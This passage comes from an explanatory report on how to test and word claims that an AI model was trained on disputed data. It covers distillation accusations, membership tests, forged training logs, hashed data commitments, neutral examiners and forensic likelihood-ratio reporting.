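Other routes would leave no trace in the weights. An agent can read a file during a search without any weight changing, and the scientists who wrote the prompt may have steered the agents with what they already knew. Mestre finds it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a large part. To check these possibilities, an examiner would need the prompt, the logs of the agents' sessions, the records of who opened stored chats, and an index of the training data, all of which Anthropic holds. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a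 user transcript, such as whether it includes a file that Claude opened on Google Drive or training examples derived from chats.

Mestre has since stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). He wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent, separate the data a model reads while working from its training data, and let researchers audit which connected services an agent can reach. The last two measures would create records that could settle a dispute like this one.

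### Accusations of distillation

In disputes over distillation, where one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model, the accuser also has logs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

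The evidence came from the accounts, not from the accused companies' models. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from industry partners. It said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, with prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and nearly half of its traffic switched to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of release.

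If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is strong evidence that the laboratories collected Claude's answers. It is weaker evidence that they trained a particular model on those answers, because Anthropic inferred that from the prompts and the timing. The post describes the account records but doesn't include them, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The accused laboratories hold the training records that could confirm or refute whether the model was trained on Claude's answers.

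OpenAI and US agencies made accusations too. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee, also in February, that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest answers. In September, the National Security Agency issued an advisory in which US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new methods had cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%, another figure that outsiders can't check.

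Anthropic's similar accusation against Alibaba in June drew a public reply. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the allegations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the method is common and legitimate, but objects to companies using it without permission. Tian didn't address the evidence about the accounts, and as an outsider he probably couldn't have. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

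A company that suspects distillation could prepare much better evidence by generating two answers to each suspicious prompt, flipping a coin to choose which one to send, and keeping the other secret. Later it would compare the suspect model's loss on both. If the sent answers had no effect on that model's training, each has an even chance of having the lower loss. Among 10,000 pairs, the sent answer would then have the lower loss in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 or more would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The coin flip provides the random draw that Zhang and colleagues require. The result wouldn't show who had trained on the answers first, since a reseller might have published them or passed them on.

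### Why open models attract more accusations

Anyone could run that last step on a model with public weights, but not on the most advanced models of the American companies making these accusations. Developers who publish their weights therefore face tests that competitors with closed models avoid. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could compute the exact probability that an open model would generate a given passage, while Ahmed and colleagues had to extract text from commercial chatbots by prompting them.

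More testing also means more false alarms. If twenty groups each run an independent test with a 5% false positive rate on an open model that was never trained on their data, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a false positive. A closed model that was trained on the data may never be tested. Someone who counted accusations could easily conclude that open developers take more data than closed ones.

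A court can reduce this bias by ordering a closed developer to let an examiner compute the same scores on its weights. Journalists and researchers, who can't compel access, can report how many models they tried and which ones they couldn't test. Developers that publish their training data as well as their weights, such as the Allen Institute, are the easiest to accuse and to clear because anyone can search the data.

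### Inspection without exposure

Inspecting a training set can expose other people's personal details, text under confidential licences, and the developer's choice of data, which competitors would like to know. The accuser also has material to protect. Our publisher's reports contain patients' histories, and its commentaries are its product. If it pastes them into the company's chatbot to test whether the model was trained on them, it gives the company the text, and the company may then train a later model on it.

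It's safer to run the tests on a copy of the weights disconnected from the company's systems. To search the training data, both sides can list every run of 13 consecutive words in their texts and hash each run with the same secret key. An examiner then compares the hashes without reading either side's text. A 300-word commentary has 288 such runs. If 280 of them occur in a single training document, the examiner can ask to see only that document.

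This method misses paraphrases, and a few matches may be common phrases. The examiner should also limit the number of searches, because a party could otherwise learn what is in the other side's collection by submitting repeated guesses.

### A log that leaves out the disputed text

The company might answer an accusation with a training log that doesn't contain the case reports. A training log lists the weights after each step and the batch of data used for it. To check it, someone repeats each step and accepts it if

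distance between the logged and the recomputed weights ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance for differences between computers.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) that a developer can fabricate a training log that omits a disputed item. For each step that used the item, the developer draws many batches without it and picks the one whose update is closest to the real one. Suppose the real batch moved a model's two weights by (0.30, −0.10) and another batch would have moved them by (0.31, −0.10). The distance between the updates is 0.01, so the false entry passes if the tolerance is 0.02. The researchers could produce a false log that passed for at least 98.8% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs.

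A developer accused of training on an item may respond with a training log that leaves the item out. The log shows only that the developer could have reached almost the same weights without the item. A developer that did use the item can produce such a log too, so a judge who knows this should hardly change their mind on seeing one, although some researchers argue that these logs raise reasonable doubt about any claim that an item was in the training data.

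The log also doesn't change a test's error rate. If the publisher's canary ranks first among 1,000 strings, the chance of that result if the model wasn't trained on it is still one in 1,000, even if the developer can later find other data that leads to the same weights. For an ordinary case report, nobody knows the false positive rate, so the publisher's evidence is weak with or without the log.

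Kong and colleagues also found that their method fails for outliers (items unlike the rest of the data), and proved this for simple linear models. A canary is an outlier by design, and a report on a very rare disease may be one too. Their experiments used small image classifiers. In language model training, one report is a tiny part of a batch, which might make it easier to replace, but searching for substitute batches would take far more computation.

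The best protection is to have the developer commit to a fixed version of its records before any dispute begins. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and also lets others verify how each batch was chosen. If a random number outside the developer's control determines the batches, the developer can't substitute more convenient ones later.

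### Records fixed in advance

A developer can commit to a set of training data without revealing it. It hashes each document, then hashes each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash remains. It publishes that hash with a date. Changing any document would change the final hash. To prove that a document was among a billion others, the developer has to reveal only about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte. If it sorted the documents' hashes first, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two adjacent hashes that its hash would have fallen between. But changing a single comma gives a document a different hash, so the proof of absence covers only the exact text.

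The published hash doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that data. To show this, a proof-of-training-data protocol combines the hash with a training log, and a checker reruns some of the logged steps. Suppose the checker reruns 100 random steps out of 100,000. It has a 99.4% chance of rerunning at least one falsified step if the developer falsified 5% of them to hide a large dataset, but only a 0.1% chance if the developer falsified a single step to hide one report. Even if the checker reruns a falsified step, it will notice only if its result differs from the logged one by more than the allowed tolerance.

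A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out every step of a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went in. Akgül and colleagues describe a system for proving that a fine-tuned model came from a given public model, a committed dataset and a declared training procedure. The system covers only a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added weights. They report that each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and that anyone can check the final proof, which is 4 to 6 megabytes, in under 0.2 seconds.

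If a step covers 2,048 tokens, proving one pass through the publisher's 60 million tokens would take about six to eleven days. On the same setup, proving a pass through Olmo 3's pre-training data would take more than 1,500 years. The preprint also includes long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, which is a reason to be cautious about its figures until somebody reproduces them.

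| Record | What it can establish | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | A path from the listed data to the weights | Storing many copies of the weights | Whether someone made up the path afterwards |
| Committed hashes | Which exact texts the developer had committed to by a certain date | Very little | Whether the model trained on them, or on anything else |
| Proof-of-training-data protocol | That the log holds up wherever the checker reran it | Rerunning part of the training | Small omissions, and where the data came from |
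| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | That the committed data and declared procedure produced the model | Far more computation than the fine-tuning itself | What the original model trained on, and where the data came from |

None of these records would show that a developer had rewritten the case reports before committing to its data. If the hospital software firm fine-tuned a model that had already learned the reports in pre-training, even a flawless proof of the fine-tuning would not cover them. It's also too late to lock the records in advance for models that already exist.

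### A neutral examiner

A court or the parties can appoint an examiner who works for neither side and follows a plan that both sides agree on beforehand. In the publisher's case, the plan could run like this:

1. The parties write down the exact claim, the disputed reports, the versions of the model, the tests and the thresholds. They deposit the plan before anyone runs a test.
2. The company deposits the weights, the training data and the logs in a secure room. The publisher deposits its reports.
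3. The examiner searches the data first, for exact text and for near-copies, and uses the logs to check that this data produced this model.
4. If records are missing, the examiner tests the model on a mixture of disputed reports, admitted training texts and texts that the company certainly didn't use. The person who runs the tests doesn't know which is which.
5. The examiner reports every result, including the failures, and releases only the totals and the matching passages.

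This would stop either side from publishing only the results it likes, and it would let the publisher benefit from evidence it can't see. The mixture in step 4 would reveal a test that is too weak to find anything or that flags unused reports too readily. Under the arrangement used by the *New York Times* and OpenAI, by contrast, the newspaper's own lawyers and experts did the searching.

An examiner can't establish the membership test's error rate without comparable reports that weren't used in training. If none are available, the test is as doubtful in a secure room as anywhere else. The search also depends on the company handing over everything. If it leaves out one mid-training dataset, the examiner might notice that the logs refer to missing files, but not if someone had edited the logs as well. Rerunning a few training steps from the saved weights is a useful check, though it could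 cost more than a small publisher's claim is worth.

A plan fixed in advance can also be too rigid. While searching for the reports, the examiner may find something unexpected, such as a folder of files with a subscriber's name in every footer. The plan should let the examiner report such discoveries, but separately from the agreed tests. An unexpected pattern in the model's scores needs more caution, and the examiner should confirm it on reports the parties set aside at the start.

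## How should a limited claim about training data be worded?

An expert who has tested a model should state how much more probable the findings are if the developer used the disputed data than if a specific alternative is true. The court then decides whether the developer probably did use the data, because that also depends on evidence the expert hasn't seen. Forensic scientists developed this division of labour for traces such as DNA and glass, which courts can misread in much the same ways as findings about a model.

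### What the finding is evidence for

Forensic scientists sort the competing accounts in a case, which they call propositions, into levels. Offence-level propositions concern whether the defendant committed a crime, such as murder in an example from the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions*. Activity-level propositions concern what someone did, such as kicking in a window. Source-level propositions concern where a trace came from, such as whether glass on a jacket came from that window. DNA analysts add a sub-source level for DNA that they can't attribute to a particular material, such as blood.

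Strong evidence at one level can be weak at the next. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives an example in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. An assault suspect has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so a huge likelihood ratio for its source doesn't help the court, but the court might still mistake it for strong evidence of the assault. Gill (2019) gives the general rule that experts can't carry the value of DNA profile evidence over from one level to a higher one.

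Most claims on the provenance ladder are source-level, because they concern where a model's knowledge or wording came from. "The company downloaded the reports through a subscriber's account" is an activity-level claim. "The company infringed our copyright" is the civil counterpart of an offence-level claim, and an expert on language models should leave it to the judge.

ENFSI also warns experts not to change the propositions to suit the results. Suppose the police accuse a man of kicking in a double-glazed window, and the expert expects to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes but finds only two, both from the same pane. The expert should weigh that small number against the original accusation, and not switch to the easier question of whether the two fragments came from that pane. Our publisher would make this mistake if it accused the hospital firm of fine-tuning many times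 on the whole database and expected dozens of extracts, but got one and reported only how unlikely that one was to arise by chance.

### Strength of evidence and probability of use

The likelihood ratio fits this division of labour because the expert supplies a ratio, while the judge or jury starts with odds based on the other evidence and multiplies them by that ratio. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with laying the groundwork for this approach in 1977.

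The usual mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat the probability of the finding as the probability of the accusation. If a test flags only 1% of reports that weren't used in training, a reader might conclude that a flagged report has a 99% chance of having been in the training data, although that chance also depends on how likely that was before the test. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, therefore supplies a standard paragraph for experts' reports explaining that support for one proposition over another doesn't make it the more likely of the two.

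There is a useful check on any claimed likelihood ratio. SWGDAM (2025), a North American working group on DNA analysis, calls it Turing's rule:

probability of a likelihood ratio of x or more, if the data was not used ≤ 1/x

Every finding with a ratio of at least x is at least x times as probable if the developer used the data as if it didn't. The probabilities of all such findings can't add up to more than 1 if the developer used the data, so they can't add up to more than 1/x if it didn't. An expert's method should therefore give ratios of 100 or more to at most about 10 of 1,000 comparable reports the developer didn't use. If it gives them to 60, the ratios are too high.

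### Putting the ratio into words

Many forensic laboratories translate likelihood ratios into standard phrases, but they don't all use the same ones:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the claim | SWGDAM: support for the claim | Forensic Science Regulator: the finding is… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Limited | Slightly more probable (from about 3) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | Limited | More probable |
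| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Moderate | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Moderate | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | Strong | No phrase |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | Very strong | No phrase |

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026), the study of marked data, reported a likelihood ratio of about 73 and treats it as strong evidence. ENFSI would call it moderate support, and SWGDAM would call it limited support. *SIGIL* also labels a result "training data membership proved" whenever a score passes the threshold, even at a false positive rate of 5%. The study simulated its 36,000 trials and trained no models. At the 5% rate, the test caught 55.7% of simulated models trained on unaltered marked text, so passing the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 11.

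*Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) also points out that the phrases can't be used to combine evidence, because nobody can multiply "moderate" by "strong". It also describes the weak evidence effect, in which people who hear that a finding gives "weak support" to the prosecution conclude that it favours the defence.

Stating a likelihood ratio as a number may not make it easier to understand. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand likelihood ratios and concluded that the research doesn't show which format works best. People may notice a difference between two ratios only if the ratios fall on opposite sides of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, a jury might treat ratios of 4 and 73 alike. In one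 experiment, people gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoe print. Morrison and colleagues also argue that "strong support" doesn't express a likelihood ratio, whereas calling the evidence "much more probable if the company used the report than if it did not" does.

The safest wording gives the likelihood ratio and both propositions, and adds a standard phrase only if it helps. SWGDAM tells laboratories never to use the phrase without the number. It also wants reports to include the whole scale, but Marquis and colleagues advise against this because it makes a low ratio look useless, even though one can decide a close case. They suggest showing how the ratio would change several starting probabilities, so that the court can choose the starting point. A ratio of 4, for example, raises 10% to 31%, 50% to 80% and 90% to 97%.

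### What a sound statement contains

A statement about training data should give:

1. The exact claim, including what counts as a match. Ertan and colleagues, for instance, ask whether a developer used a text or any version with the same meaning, which is much broader than asking about its wording.
2. The alternative. A bare denial ("the company did not use the report") tends to make the ratio look as large as possible, as the Forensic Science Regulator warns. "The company trained on open journals and on web pages that quote the report" is a fairer opponent. If the company offers no account of its own, the expert can propose one, label it as the expert's, and offer to redo the evaluation if the company responds.
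3. The version of the model, the date, the settings, and whether the expert had text output, token probabilities or weights.
4. The test and threshold fixed in advance, with any later analyses listed separately. Banaei and colleagues state that they had specified only their basic test beforehand and that the improved versions were exploratory.
5. The false positive and true positive rates, and the models and texts used to measure them.
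6. The controls, such as a control model, a blind baseline, or texts that the company admits using.
7. The number of tests, prompts, texts and models tried, including those that found nothing.
8. What the finding does not show, particularly about the next claim up the ladder.

ENFSI asks experts to write down, before a test, what they might find and how probable each result would be under each proposition. If the probabilities are about the same under each proposition, the test can't help, and the expert should tell the client so. An expert should probably tell a publisher with no comparable unused reports that membership scores can't help.

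### Five findings about the medical database

Suppose the publisher's expert has five findings. The activation difference comes from the hospital firm's fine-tuned model, and the other four come from the company's model.

The weakest finding is a feature that is active on descriptions of one rare disease. The publisher's press office writes, "The model's internal features are consistent with training on our database." They are equally consistent with training on open journals. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to avoid "consistent with" when the other side has offered no account, because the finding may fit that side's account just as well. The expert can write:

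> We trained five sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, and four of them contained a feature that is active on descriptions of this disease. We would expect the same in a model trained only on journals and textbooks, so the finding does not help decide whether the company used the database.

For the hospital firm's model, the average activation difference translates into "radiology" and related words. "The model's activations reveal that the firm fine-tuned it on our radiology cases" goes too far, because the words name a subject and not an owner. Even the subject is an inference, as the cat-loving model trained on lists of numbers showed. A better statement is:

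> When we translated the difference between the original and fine-tuned models into words, we got radiology terms. This did not happen with any of the ten control models we fine-tuned on other medical text. This supports the claim that the firm's data covered radiology, not only other branches of medicine. It is not evidence of whose data it was.

Ten clean controls are too few to justify a large likelihood ratio. At 95% confidence, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 26%, so the expert can't rule out a ratio of 4 or less.

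The third finding is a membership score for one report, from a test with a false positive rate of 1% on a public benchmark. "There is a 99% probability that the company trained on this report" commits the prosecutor's fallacy, and it also borrows an error rate from other texts and another model. ENFSI's rule is that an expert who can't assign a likelihood ratio can't evaluate the finding. All that remains is a factual report:

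> The report's score passed the threshold we had fixed in advance, as did the scores of 1% of the unused texts in the benchmark. We do not know the corresponding rate for reports on rare diseases or for this model, so we cannot say how strongly the score supports the claim that the company used the report.

Under better conditions, the claim could include a ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, though not a very large one. Banaei and colleagues used a separate threshold for each source and standardised scores token by token. They identified 31.4% of the documents used in training at a false positive rate of 1%, a ratio of about 31, but this required a reference model that no outsider has.

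The model has also written out 60 words of the editors' commentary. "This proves that the company copied our database" ignores everyone else who might have posted the passage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the passage would have reached the training data through a quotation even if the company had never used the database. If the company did use the database, the passage was certainly there. The likelihood ratio for use of the database is then at most 1/0.2, or 5, however long the extract is. For the narrower claim about the wording, the ratio is enormous:

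> We gave the model only the report's title. On the third of five prompts, it wrote 60 consecutive words of the commentary. We judge this to be at least 1,000 times more probable if the training data contained the passage, or a near-copy, than if it did not. We found no copy on the open web, but our search could have missed one. The result does not show that the training data contained the rest of the report, or where the company got the passage.

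Finally, the publisher's canary had the third-lowest loss of 1,000 strings. "There is only a 0.3% chance that the company did not use our reports" is the prosecutor's fallacy again. The expert can write:

> We drew one string at random from a list of 1,000, deposited a record of the draw with a notary, and published the string with every new report. We tested only this model. If the company had not trained it on any text containing the string, the string would have had at most a 0.3% chance of ranking third or better. The result does not show which reports the company used, how many it used, or whether it got them from our website.

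To turn this into a likelihood ratio, the expert also needs to know how often a model trained on the canary would rank it in the first three. If that happens 30% of the time, the ratio is 100. If it happens every time, the ratio reaches its maximum of 333 (1 divided by 0.003), which is still only moderately strong support on ENFSI's scale.

### Reporting that nothing turned up

The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact, from "None of the material was present", which may be false. "An independent audit has confirmed that the model was not trained on the database" makes the same leap. If the expert tried and failed to extract anything from one report, a correct statement would be:

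> We tried to extract passages from this report and recovered none. The same procedure recovered passages from 4 of 100 medical papers that the company admits using. Our failure is about 1.04 times as likely if the company did not use the report as if it did, which is almost no evidence either way.

If the procedure had recovered passages from 95 of the 100 papers, the figure would be about 20 instead of 1.04.

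Nik Khah found that loss-based tests detected no membership signal above the noise for a sentence until the training data contained more than 1,000 copies of it. An unremarkable loss is therefore close to what we would expect for a report that the company used once in training.

Calling every negative result "inconclusive" is also a mistake, because it discards evidence that may help the accused. Weinberg's procedure does this, even though at the rates given above, a negative result would be about twice as probable for a model that hadn't trained on the marked text as for one that had. SWGDAM advises against an "inconclusive zone" and wants laboratories to report low ratios as they are, including those that favour the defence.

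| Finding | Highest claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for a rare disease | Subject | Any source that covers the disease |
| Activation difference naming radiology | Subject of the fine-tuning data | Whose radiology text it was |
| Membership score with no relevant error rate | None | Whether the report is just easy to predict |
| 60-word extract | Dataset, and one passage of the work | Quotations, reposted copies, the rest of the report |
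| Canary ranked third of 1,000 | Dataset | Which reports, and whose copy |
| No passages extracted | None | Whether the method would have found anything |

None of these findings supports a file claim.

### Combining findings that overlap

The publisher will want to add everything up. If two findings are independent under both propositions, their likelihood ratios multiply. Otherwise, the general rule is:

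combined ratio = ratio for the first finding × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose the loss test flags 40% of used reports and 10% of unused ones, a ratio of 4, and the Zlib test has the same rates. Both scores start from the same loss, so they tend to flag the same reports. Suppose Zlib also flags 90% of the used reports that the loss test flagged and 80% of the unused reports it flagged. Zlib then multiplies the ratio by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for a combined ratio of 4.5. Multiplying 4 by 4, as if the tests were independent, would give 16. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this error double-counting and notes that a court may be unable to spot it without an expert's help.

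Findings from different methods can also overlap. A low loss on the commentary and a 60-word extract from it both depend on whether that wording was in the training data. If there is a 20% chance that the wording got there through a quotation, the two findings together can't give a likelihood ratio above 5 for use of the database. Extracts from two reports could give a ratio of up to 25 if other people had quoted the reports independently, each with a 20% chance. If the same subscriber would have posted both reports on the same forum, the limit is 5.

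*Interpreting small quantities of DNA* uses Bayesian networks for cases with many interacting findings. A Bayesian network is a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached to each link. In the publisher's case, one link would run from "the company used the database" to "the wording was in the training data". Links would run from the wording to the extract and the low loss, and another would run to the wording from a forum post. Most of the probabilities would be rough guesses, but the expert would have to state them, and the company could then challenge each one.

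The diagram also shows what further evidence is worth collecting. A third membership score on the same commentary would add almost nothing, but a canary hidden in the code of the publisher's pages could add much more, because a subscriber who pastes a report into a forum usually copies the text without the code.
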